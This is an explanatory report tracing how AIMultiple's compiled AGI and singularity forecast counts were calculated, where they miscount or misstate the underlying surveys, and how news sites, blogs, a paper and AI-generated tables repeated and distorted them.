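# How the press and others have cited AIMultiple's AGI and singularity forecast figures

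## What AIMultiple's article is and how its numbers are made

AIMultiple is a technology research firm that publishes benchmarks and product comparisons for business buyers. Since mid-2017 it has also kept a web article on when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks. Cem Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst, writes the article. He compiles surveys of AI researchers, dates given by well-known people, and estimates from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public post predictions. He puts a running count of these predictions in the article's title. News sites, blogs and teaching material have repeated one such count, 8,590, together with the date "around 2040", as a summary of what experts think.

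AIMultiple traces its history to 2017, when its founding team began writing for technology buyers, and became a company in 2019. Its employees own all of it. It earns its income from consulting, research for investors, and benchmarking subscriptions sold to AI labs and software vendors, according to its *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis*. The timeline article is free to read. Under AIMultiple's *Editorial policy*, one analyst drafts each article, a second reviews it, and Dilmegani finalizes it and appears as its author. Other people conducted all the surveys in the timeline article, and AIMultiple did the selecting, summarizing, counting and averaging.

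### The terms, and how they move the date

The singularity is a hypothetical period of runaway growth in machine intelligence. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* (version of 9 November 2026) describes it similarly but also treats it as another name for AGI. The two can occur many years apart. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (version of 2 May 2025) noted in one place that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects AGI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. The November 2026 list of AGI predictions gives only 2045 as Kurzweil's date.

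Researchers who run surveys mostly avoid the terms "AGI" and "singularity" and define their own milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey in the compilation, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. It uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), used the same label for a less demanding milestone, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Dilmegani labels the Müller and Bostrom result a forecast of AGI and the AI Impacts result a forecast of HLMI, but includes both in the same timeline.

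Small changes in wording can greatly affect these forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents about HLMI and another group, of 774 people, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. The first group gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, while the second gave an even chance of reaching its milestone by 2116. The researchers found the gap surprising because the two milestones look like nearly the same event, and they could not say for certain what caused it.

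An "even chance" date, or 50% date, is the year by which a person or group gives a milestone a 50% probability of having happened. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing, and took the median answer to each. The median year for 50% was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people named very distant years. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year by which the averaged curve gave a 50% probability that HLMI would be feasible.

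These percentages are probabilities that respondents assigned, but it is easy to mistake them for shares of respondents. The 2024 version of AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* made that mistake with Müller and Bostrom's results, reporting that 10% of participants thought AGI likely by 2022 and 90% by 2075. The median respondent had given a 10% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. By May 2025, Dilmegani had corrected the wording for 2075 to a 90% chance.

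### From 1,700 predictions to 10,000

The article has changed constantly since 2017, and its answer has changed with it.

| Version | Total in the title | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,700 | Before the end of the century |
| 2 May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 according to surveys of researchers; around 2030 according to entrepreneurs |
| 26 February 2026 | 9,800 | The 2040s according to surveys; around the 2030s according to forecasting platforms; a few years according to entrepreneurs |
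| 9 November 2026 | 10,000 | Between the late 2020s and the early 2030s |

The 1,700 people AIMultiple counted in 2024 were all survey participants. They came from five surveys, whose stated sizes add up to 1,693. AIMultiple wrote that a majority in every survey expected the singularity before 2060, but by its own summary, only 45% of the 32 experts in one of them, from 2019, gave a date before 2060.

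The total then grew fivefold before May. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* describes an update of 18 February 2025 with approximately 8,600 predictions. Nearly half of the growth came from two surveys too recent for the 2024 version. Slightly more came from people who had answered questions on Metaculus, whom AIMultiple had not counted before. The questions it chose dated from 2020 and 2022.

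In the May 2025 version, Dilmegani also gave "around 2040" as the date for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose actual result was 2047. By February 2026, the article's answer for surveys had become "2040s", according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *AGI/Singularity Timing*.

### Adding up to 8,590

Dilmegani does not print the sum behind the May 2025 title, but three figures on the page produce it exactly:

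5,288 survey respondents + 3,290 Metaculus participants + 12 named individuals = 8,590.

The Metaculus figure is itself the sum of the participants in four questions (172, 81, 1,563 and 1,474), so anyone who answered all four is counted four times. The number of different people could be as low as 1,563, if everyone who answered the smaller questions also answered the largest, or as high as 3,290, if nobody answered more than one. The questions concern different achievements, from a long adversarial Turing test to the first "weakly general" AI system, and the answers range from 2026 to 2035.

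The survey figure is harder to reconstruct. Dilmegani refers to five surveys in the introduction, 15 in the caption to the timeline and 10 in the section that describes them, though that section lists nine.

| Survey, as listed in May 2025 | Stated size | What respondents dated |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Several human-level achievements |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 550 | Most professions at a typical human's level |
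| Authors at two machine-learning conferences, published 2017 | 352 | HLMI |
| Ross Gruetzemacher, 2018 | 165 | 99% of paid tasks |
| Baobao Zhang, 2019 | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| AGI timing survey, 2019 | 32 | The singularity |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 2025 | 475 | Nothing |
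| Sum | 5,407 | |

The sum is 119 more than the figure Dilmegani uses, and it is too high as a count of predictions. The AAAI panel did not ask for a date, as Dilmegani points out, and leaving it out reduces the total to 4,932. Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people and got 170 responses, so about 380 of the "550 participants" made no prediction. (The slip is understandable, because Müller and Bostrom call everyone they invited a "participant".) Subtracting those 380 leaves 4,552. Of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey, 1,714 gave the answers used to estimate the HLMI date. The listed surveys therefore contain at most 3,488 forecasts of the kind the title implies. These probably came from fewer than 3,488 people, since AI Impacts recruited from authors at the same two conferences in both 2022 and 2023.

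Each of the 12 individuals adds one prediction. One of them is Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, whose date is listed as 2040. The entry is based on a remark in which Winston said that people had been promising human-level intelligence in 20 years for the past 50, and that "forced into a corner" he would say 20 years too. In 2021 a reader commented that Winston had probably been joking. Dilmegani replied, "We should have read the source more carefully," and adjusted the text, but Winston's 2040 date was still on the list in November 2026.

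The newer total of 10,000 is also hard to reconcile with the sources described. Dilmegani now writes of 11 surveys with more than 6,000 AI researchers and experts, but describes only nine that asked for a date. One is the newly added Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that questioned 205 experts, 52 forecasters with strong track records and 601 members of the public in spring 2026. The stated sample sizes add up to more than 6,000 only if those 601 members of the public are counted as experts and the AAAI panel, which still supplies no date, is included. He also cites 18 individual forecasters but lists 14.

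### The chart and the headline

The chart at the top of the article has separate lines for scientists, individuals and forecasting platforms. For each line, Dilmegani plots the weighted average of the predictions made each year, but he does not state the weights. If they are numbers of participants, the two Metaculus questions from 2022 in the May 2025 version (172 people at 2029, 81 people at 2035) would make a single point at about 2031. The method never pools all 10,000 predictions into one estimate, so the total count does not determine the date. The free download of the data in the charts and tables has 274 data points.

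When only one or two surveys fall in each year, a line of yearly averages can move because the question changed. In May 2026 a reader asked why the scientists' line showed 2045 for 2012 and 2068 for 2018. Sıla Ermut, the AIMultiple analyst who researched the article, answered that scientists had probably come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence was. That may be so, but the chart is poor evidence for it. The 2045 figure is the middle of the range that Dilmegani reports for Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the 2068 figure is the result of Gruetzemacher's survey, which asked different people to date a more demanding milestone.

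The headline of November 2026 does not come from the surveys either. Further down the same page, Dilmegani writes that most surveys put the 50% date between 2047 and 2061, well over a decade after the headline's "late 2020s to early 2030s". The earlier answer is hard to defend on the ground that most of the surveys are old and AI has moved quickly since, because the newest survey on the page also gives later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questioned experts in April and May 2026 and asked them to assume that AGI will arrive. The median expert gave a 50% date of 2050, and even the 25% date, 2039, falls after the period in the headline.

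The dates that fit come from Metaculus users (2028, 2029 and 2033, depending on the question) and company heads such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2027) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (2028–2029). In February 2026 the quick answer still gave separate dates for researchers, platforms and entrepreneurs. By November it gave one period for all of them, with no explanation of how Dilmegani arrived at it.

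Dilmegani warns readers that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers, which he says is to be expected "as they benefit from increased interest in AI". He also has a section on past over-optimism, which includes AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that radiologists would soon be unnecessary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a related pattern in which forecasters place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. Dilmegani's warnings are sound, but they appear well below the quick answer at the top of the page.

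### What the firm gains from being cited

AIMultiple promotes how often it is cited. According to Dilmegani's biography under the article, Business Insider, Forbes, the Washington Post, the World Economic Forum and the European Commission, among others, have cited his work. On its About page, AIMultiple lists "Cited 2,700+ times in peer-reviewed research" first among its achievements, ahead of its roughly 300,000 monthly visitors. Both figures cover everything the firm publishes, not just the timeline article. On an early press page, the firm asked organizations to tell it if they were using it as a source.

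The November 2026 version of the article includes a ready-made reference in several formats, with a note that pasting the one with a link "preserves the backlink". A backlink is a link from another site, and search engines tend to rank a page higher when it has many of them. Readers who find AIMultiple through search are worth money to it, because vendors who subscribe to its benchmarking get, among other things, a link shown to those readers beside their product's name.

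This isn't improper, and a ready-made reference also helps people credit the source correctly. But a large number in a title is useful to a firm that wants other sites to quote it, whether or not AIMultiple chose the number for that reason.

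## Who repeated the figures, and in what words

All the dated repetitions are from 2025 or later, after the total in AIMultiple's title had risen from 1,700 to about 8,600. Live Science was probably the first news site to report the new total, in its article about the update of 18 February 2025. ZME Science, a popular-science site, also used it that year, as did UNILAD Tech in June and the Daily Mail in October. The Latvian news site BB.LV then ran a version of the Daily Mail's story titled *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth*. Jim Shimabukuro, editor of the online ETC Journal, quoted the same story at length in an article he produced with ChatGPT's help.

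Outside the news, the analytics company Enterra Solutions and the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, repeated the figures on their blogs. Dan McCreary's online course includes them on a page called *AGI Predicted Dates*. The academic paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites Dilmegani and his colleague Ermut among recent surveys. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*, a reference page last edited in January 2026, lists AIMultiple in its table of expert surveys.

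The closest thing to an earlier citation is in *Timeline of AI timelines*, where Sebastian put AIMultiple's article on a list of material still to add, near a Guardian article from February 2024. Older uses may well exist. Search tools cover open web pages fairly well but miss many slide decks, newsletters, broadcasts and deleted pages, so consultants or officials could have used the figures without leaving a findable trace. A list of citations also shows only where the figures appeared, not how many people read them.

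| Date | Where | Name for the source | What made up the total | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, after 18 February | Live Science | "New analysis of thousands of expert opinions" | About 8,600 predictions from "scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs" | AIMultiple and Dilmegani |
| Undated, probably early 2025 | Lifeboat Foundation | "New analysis" | "Nearly 8,600 expert predictions" | None in the text, but AIMultiple's title heads the post |
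| 2025 | ZME Science | "Sweeping analysis" | Predictions from 8,590 "scientists, entrepreneurs, and AI researchers" | None in the text |
| April 2025 or later | *AGI Predicted Dates* | "Survey" | 8,590 predictions | AIMultiple |
| 11 October 2025 | Daily Mail, as quoted by Shimabukuro | "Combined surveys" | "8,590 AI experts" | Dilmegani |
| 11 October 2025 | BB.LV | "New report" | "8,590 scientists and entrepreneurs", later "8,590 AI experts" | AIMultiple and Dilmegani |
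| October 2025 | El Louadi and Ben Romdhane | One of several surveys | No total | Dilmegani and Ermut, with a reference |
| January 2026 | Longterm Wiki | "Meta-Analysis" | 9,300 predictions | AIMultiple, with a link |

### How predictions became experts

In May 2025 Dilmegani described the 8,590 predictions as coming from scientists, leading entrepreneurs and the "community", by which he meant Metaculus users. By his count, those users supplied 3,290 of the predictions, or 38%. None of the news reports above mentioned them when describing the total. Live Science and ZME Science listed only researchers, experts and entrepreneurs, and the Daily Mail called all the forecasters AI experts.

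Some Metaculus users know the field well, but anyone can open an account. The new label is also misleading, because a reader who hears of surveys covering 8,590 AI experts will picture about three times as many researchers as the 2,778 who took part in the largest survey in the compilation.

AIMultiple had itself used the label "expert". Its 2024 title was "1700 expert opinions of AGI", which was reasonable because everyone it counted then had answered a survey of specialists. AIMultiple had dropped the word from the title by the time it added Metaculus users to the total, so reporters brought the label back just after it had stopped being accurate. Dilmegani's text on the May 2025 page gave them some encouragement, because it said the chart drew on 15 surveys and on answers from "8,590 AI researchers, scientists, and participants in prediction markets". Someone reading quickly could conclude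 that all 8,590 had taken part in surveys, and the Daily Mail's phrase is close to Dilmegani's description without the prediction-market participants.

Live Science reported separately that 5,288 people had answered the surveys, so its readers could notice the difference. It didn't explain where the more than 3,000 other predictions came from.

### An update treated as a new study

Live Science wrote that Dilmegani had "conducted" the analysis on 18 February, but that day he had updated a page that AIMultiple had kept since 2017. Live Science itself reported that the predictions dated from 2009 to 2023, so even the latest was more than a year old. Yet in its subheading it credited the new analysis with "slashing 20 years off previous predictions", which suggested that expert opinion had just changed.

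The article also opened with the claim that AGI is "a matter of when, not if". Dilmegani's page includes a similar line and a section headed "Why experts believe AGI is inevitable", but the argument in that section is his own. He argues that human intelligence is fixed and machine intelligence is growing, so machines will overtake people unless they meet some hard limit. Live Science presented his points about computing power and quantum computers as reasons why scientists consider AGI certain. None of the surveys on the page reports respondents giving those reasons, and in one small 2019 survey, 21% of the 32 experts said the singularity would never occur. The Daily Mail and BB.LV later used the same "if" and "when" wording about the singularity.

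Dilmegani wrote on his page that, according to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, high-level machine intelligence "is estimated to occur until 2040". He presumably meant "by 2040", and he left out the probability. Live Science turned this into AGI arriving "by 2040 at the latest", which presents a 50% chance as a certainty. ZME Science reported the same figure more accurately, as a 50% chance.

Live Science was more careful at the end of its article, where it devoted the last paragraph to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had argued in October 2024 that current approaches cannot lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun also objects to the term AGI because, he says, any one person masters only a narrow range of tasks. The headline mentioned the disagreement too.

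Besides the number, ZME Science repeated Dilmegani's phrase that entrepreneurs are "even more bullish" and two of his three examples of failed optimism (Herbert Simon's forecast and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project). It also followed him in citing Microsoft's report on GPT-4, LeCun's wish to retire the term AGI, and the objection that intelligence doesn't solve every problem. ZME Science doesn't name Dilmegani or his firm in the text. It added, among other things, remarks by Ray Kurzweil and a 2021 review of the risks of AGI. It also added that many researchers a decade ago thought AGI was a century away, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys from the 2010s on Dilmegani's page, whose 50% dates fall between 2040 and 2068.

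Still, ZME Science warned readers about the earliest dates, explaining that technology leaders have an incentive to exaggerate progress because this helps them raise money or lift their share prices. This expands on Dilmegani's own remark that entrepreneurs benefit from interest in AI.

An anonymous copy of the Live Science article replaces many of the original words with synonyms. It was apparently made without a journalist, by software that rewrites text to disguise its origin. In the copy, Dilmegani is AIMultiple's "principal psychoanalyst" and the predictions are "prognostication", but the figures 8,600 and 5,288 are unchanged.

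### From the Daily Mail to BB.LV

The longest traceable chain runs from AIMultiple to the Daily Mail, then to an outlet called Focus, then to BB.LV. The last two steps seem to have taken about a day.

According to the headline of William Hunter's Daily Mail article, scientists had revealed "the exact date when technology will surpass human intelligence", but the passages that Shimabukuro quotes contain no exact date. Hunter gave 2026 as the prediction of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and worked out "about 2027 onwards" from Sam Altman's remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. He then reported that most experts put the singularity about 20 years off, which in 2025 meant about 2045, but also that the consensus was around 2040.

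The Daily Mail had already used the most misleading parts of BB.LV's story, the phrase "8,590 AI experts" and the promise of an exact date. BB.LV, at the end of the chain, kept both. It opened by saying that scientists "have named the exact date", but the forecasts in the text below ranged from "just three months" to about 20 years.

The later steps added errors, most of which look like translation mistakes. Hunter had called Altman the chief executive "of ChatGPT creator OpenAI" and dated his remark to a 2024 essay. In BB.LV's version, Altman made the remark "while creating ChatGPT", which would put it in 2022 or earlier. Cem Dilmegani became "Jem", which is roughly how the Turkish name sounds and how it might be spelled after being transliterated into Cyrillic and back. The story had therefore probably passed through Russian or Ukrainian.

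A third slip changed the meaning of the finding. Hunter wrote that predictions had "moved a lot closer" since the release of ChatGPT, meaning that people now expected the singularity sooner. BB.LV wrote that predictions had "significantly approached reality", which suggests that experts had become better at forecasting.

The two versions also differ in what they date to 2040. Shimabukuro's quotation gives it as the consensus date for the singularity. BB.LV explained that AI must reach AGI before there can be a singularity, then gave 2040, apparently for AGI. It added a 10% chance that the singularity would follow within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Those percentages come from Müller and Bostrom's survey, where they refer to superintelligence. Dilmegani treats AGI and the singularity as the same thing, so his page gives some support to both readings.

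BB.LV also left out the best warning in the Daily Mail's story, that the chief executives behind the earliest dates had money at stake. The Daily Mail had quoted Dilmegani on their forecasts: "This optimism fuels investment, and both of these CEOs run loss-making companies". This is blunter than anything in his May 2025 article, which suggests that the newspaper had asked him for a comment. BB.LV did keep two more general cautions, Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists and Dilmegani's view that AI is still far from matching the human mind.

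### Blogs, an academic paper and AI-assisted writing

Writers outside the news mostly used the figures as background to another subject. The Lifeboat Foundation's short post is an exception because it is about the compilation itself. It contrasts older estimates of around 2060 with newer ones "as early as 2030", the date Dilmegani gave for entrepreneurs, but omits 2040, his date for surveys of researchers. The post also mentions skeptics, who doubt that machines can replicate the emotional and social sides of intelligence.

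El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list the work of Dilmegani and Ermut among surveys "conducted" in September 2025, and conclude that predicted dates are getting closer. Their reference is titled "AGI timelines: Surveying AI researchers in 2025" and has a different web address from the timeline article. If they meant the timeline article, they mistook a compilation for a survey. The newest survey in that article with a date for AGI was two years old in September 2025.

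In Shimabukuro's article, a reported date became an assumption. After quoting the Daily Mail, he asked ChatGPT about the consequences of the singularity, telling it that the singularity "is generally expected to occur within 5 to 15 years". From October 2025, that means 2030 to 2040. The Daily Mail gave 2040 as the expert consensus and attributed 2030 to "investors", who on Dilmegani's page had been entrepreneurs. Shimabukuro then asked for a story about an ordinary man's life five, fifteen and fifty years after the singularity. ChatGPT set the fifth year in 2035, so the story starts from a singularity in 2030, the most optimistic group's date, without saying where that date came from.

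McCreary's page contains a more specific error. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a table of expert predictions with a note on each source's credibility. The row for AIMultiple's "Survey of 8,590 predictions" has AGI arriving between 2040 and 2050, with a 90% likelihood by 2075. Those figures match, almost word for word, Dilmegani's summary of the Müller and Bostrom survey, which had 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013, and are not results for all 8,590 predictions. GPT-4o had evidently taken one entry from Dilmegani's list and attached the total to it. McCreary also published a second table, from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which searches the web at greater length. It leaves AIMultiple out and cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey directly, with its actual forecast of 2047.

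Tables like these also include some predictions twice, though the second one mostly avoids this by omitting AIMultiple. The GPT-4o table has a row for AIMultiple and separate rows for Amodei, Altman, Hinton, Kurzweil and Demis Hassabis, who are all among the 12 individuals in AIMultiple's total. Longterm Wiki likewise lists AIMultiple beside the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus, the two largest sources of AIMultiple's predictions. Anyone who compares the rows to see whether independent sources agree is partly comparing the same predictions with themselves.

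Longterm Wiki also calls the compilation a "meta-analysis" that "synthesized all public forecasts". A meta-analysis normally combines the results of separate studies by a stated statistical method, and Dilmegani publishes no such method for his headline date. The wiki page's data file contains a summary in a field labeled as language model output. According to that summary, the wiki page itself "aggregates 9,300+ predictions" from surveys, markets and company leaders, but the only 9,300 on the page is the figure in AIMultiple's row. The same file labels the link to AIMultiple's article "Andrej Karpathy", the name of an AI researcher who had no part in writing it.

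## How the repeated figures compare with the original surveys

The clearest mistake is the 2040 date given for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Dilmegani's page listed 2040 in May 2025, and Live Science and ZME Science both repeated it. By November 2026, Dilmegani had changed the figure to 2047.

### How 2040 spread

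The right date was easy to find, since it appears in the abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper and in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the results page that Dilmegani now cites for the survey.

A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct figure. Two outlets that both report 2047 may each have read the survey, or one may have copied the other. But a journalist who had checked the survey would have written 2047, so two outlets that both write 2040 almost certainly relied on Dilmegani. This matters most for ZME Science, which credits nobody in its text. Its phrase "50% chance" doesn't show that it checked the survey, because Dilmegani used the same words about the 2022 survey in the next entry on his page.

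Dilmegani does not explain on his page where 2040 came from. He may have taken it from only one of the two versions of the question that AI Impacts asked. About half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The rest were given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. Counting from 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally and got a combined date of 2047. Dilmegani may instead have confused the survey with Müller and Bostrom's, whose median was 2040, or mistyped the date.

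The error affected his main answer. Dilmegani wrote in May 2025 that "current surveys" put AGI around 2040 and that scientists had put it around 2060 a few years earlier. The 2023 survey was the newest on his page with a date, and no other survey he listed from the previous ten years had a 50% date near 2040. With the right figure, his answer would have been the late 2040s, and the change since the 2022 survey would have been 13 years. Live Science's claim that the analysis was "slashing 20 years off previous predictions" probably comes from subtracting 2040 from 2060.

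Live Science's article still had the wrong date in May 2026, with no correction note, and ZME Science's still had it in November 2025. Both outlets may have been unaware of the error. AIMultiple's page has a changelog, but the entries shown don't mention the new date, and an unannounced correction doesn't alert outlets that copied the old one.

The business news site PYMNTS covered the same survey when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it. Its article, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, draws on the study itself and gives the right dates for HLMI (2047) and for the automation of every occupation (2116). But it wrongly says the researchers released the survey "this month", when their preprint dated from January 2024. It also explains the gap between the two dates as a lag between technical feasibility and changes in society, even though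 the survey told both groups of respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

### How firm the 2047 date is

AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitations offered $50 for completing the survey and described its subject only vaguely, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI's future. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the respondents were unrepresentative and found none that would change the results much.

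They are more worried about the answers themselves. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, and their answers changed a great deal with the wording. Whether the question used fixed probabilities or fixed years made a difference of 17 years, and whether it asked about "every task" or "every occupation" made a difference of 69. Dilmegani's entry for the survey gives only the HLMI date, so his readers don't learn that another group of respondents to the same survey put a very similar milestone in the next century.

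That second gap appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 put full automation of labor 122 years away. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles.

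An error of seven years is small compared with differences this large. A reader who had seen 2047 instead of 2040 would still have had little idea how uncertain the date was.

### Müller and Bostrom, by way of Emerj

AIMultiple seems to have relied on a secondhand account too. In all three versions of the timeline article from 2024 to November 2026, it wrote that 550 participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey "answered the question" of when AGI is likely to happen. But Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents and did not ask them that question. They avoided the term AGI because they thought it would associate their questionnaire with a particular group of researchers.

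The wording matches an article by Emerj, a firm that researches business uses of AI. *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* mentions "the 550 participants" and gives the question as "When is AGI likely to happen?", with a note that this is a paraphrase. In 2024, AIMultiple put the paraphrase in quotation marks and left out the note. AIMultiple's description of Bostrom also resembles Emerj's. Emerj credited him with over 200 publications on superintelligence, AGI "and other topics", while AIMultiple described all 200 as being about superintelligence and AGI. Dilmegani cites Müller and Bostrom's paper, but his description of it follows Emerj's.

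Emerj correctly reported the survey's percentages as probabilities, so AIMultiple itself introduced the mistake in 2024 when it presented them as shares of participants. The 50% share was roughly right by accident. The median year respondents gave for a 50% probability of HLMI was 2040, so about half of them thought HLMI was at least as likely as not by then. The same reasoning doesn't work for the 10% and 90% figures.

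Later in the article, Emerj made its own mistake by claiming that half of Müller and Bostrom's participants saw a 90% likelihood of AGI arriving *after* 2075. About half actually saw at least a 90% chance of HLMI *by* 2075.

The survey's 2040 date also depends a lot on who replied. The largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, and its median 50% date was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts, drawn from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Their median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom advised taking the results with "some grains of salt" and wrote that they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

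Emerj's article is also the source of the 2019 survey in AIMultiple's list. Emerj asked 32 researchers with PhDs when computer intelligence would surpass human intelligence "with profound consequences for society". The most popular answer was 2036–2060, which 24% chose, followed by "likely never" at 21%. AIMultiple dropped the "likely" and reported the second answer as a prediction that the singularity "will never occur".

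In 2024 AIMultiple claimed that a majority in every survey expected the singularity before 2060. In Emerj's survey the share was 45%, but it rises to 57% without the "likely never" group, so AIMultiple may have meant a majority of those who gave a date. The claim is also doubtful for the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues now report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. (AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, before small changes to its code and data.) Those dates come from averaging all respondents' probabilities and don't show how many respondents expected HLMI before 2060.

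### Winston's and Amodei's dates

The 2040 date attributed to Patrick Winston comes from his reluctant answer of "20 years", which a reader had questioned under the article. That answer is not a forecast for 2040, because it stays 20 years away whenever someone asks. Winston was content with it because "it will be true eventually".

The entry also made the predictions look more consistent than they were. In May 2025, Dilmegani's page listed 2040 for the 2023 survey, Müller and Bostrom's survey, Winston, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had analyzed the growth of computing power used in training. The date for the 2023 survey was an error, and Winston's prediction was close to a joke.

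Dario Amodei's date also lost its qualification. Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that extremely capable AI could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In Dilmegani's list, Amodei "expects singularity by 2026", which presents a possibility as an expectation and replaces extremely capable AI with the singularity.

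Live Science put the date in its headline, "AGI could now arrive as early as 2026". The words "could" and "as early as" make the headline closer to what Amodei wrote than Dilmegani's entry is. But the article is about some 8,600 predictions, and readers can't tell from the headline that the date is one person's and is among the most optimistic on the list.

Anthropic later gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the likely date, which is closer to Dilmegani's "expects". In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). Dilmegani's list now gives 2027 for Amodei, which is still a single year, whereas Amodei gave a range and said "may".

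### Merging unlike surveys

Even with every figure corrected, the surveys would not add up to one date. Their respondents were forecasting different things.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% date | 50% date for automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Third-grade exam; Turing test; Nobel-level research | 2030; 2040; 2045 | Not asked |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions at a typical human's level | 2040 | Not asked |
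| Authors at two conferences, 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | 2138 |
| Ross Gruetzemacher, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | Not asked |
| Baobao Zhang, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |

Forecast dates depend on which achievement a survey asks about. At the AGI-09 conference, the same 21 people gave dates 15 years apart for different achievements. The choice of respondents can matter just as much. According to Dilmegani's own summary of the 2016 survey, Asian researchers expected AGI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

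Averaging the surveys would not have produced "around 2040", although Live Science wrote that Dilmegani's results came from "an averaging of the data". Without the small 2009 conference survey, the dates in the third column average about 2053 when weighted by number of respondents, or about 2050 with the mistaken 2040 in place of 2047. Neither average means much, because each combines answers about different milestones.

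The weights are a problem too, because Dilmegani's participant numbers don't all count the same thing. He includes people who never replied to Müller and Bostrom and people who never saw the HLMI question in 2023. For Zhang's survey, though, he counts only the 296 people left after exclusions, out of 524 who had responded, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). An average weighted by these numbers would give some surveys more influence than others only because of how Dilmegani counted participants.

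A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the respondents were. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, only four years after the survey. Someone worried about being unprepared might care more about that figure than about 2047.

Live Science had a related problem with Dilmegani's range of dates. He wrote that most surveys "indicate a 50% probability of achieving AGI between 2040 and 2061", apparently meaning that their dates for a 50% chance of AGI fell within that range. Live Science reported a 50% probability that human-level AI would arrive between those years. On that reading, the other 50% covers arrival before 2040, after 2061 or never, which is not what the surveys found.

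### A survey that keeps its conditions

Each AGI date from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) depends on a detailed definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

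In April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert answered 80%. The panel's 50% date of 2050 assumes this agreement occurs, and on the same assumption the median expert gave a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave a median of 80%, but their 50% date was slightly earlier, 2047.

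An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, combined with a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, implies about a 40% chance by 2050. On the same figures, the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it shows why "experts say 2050" would be a misleading summary.

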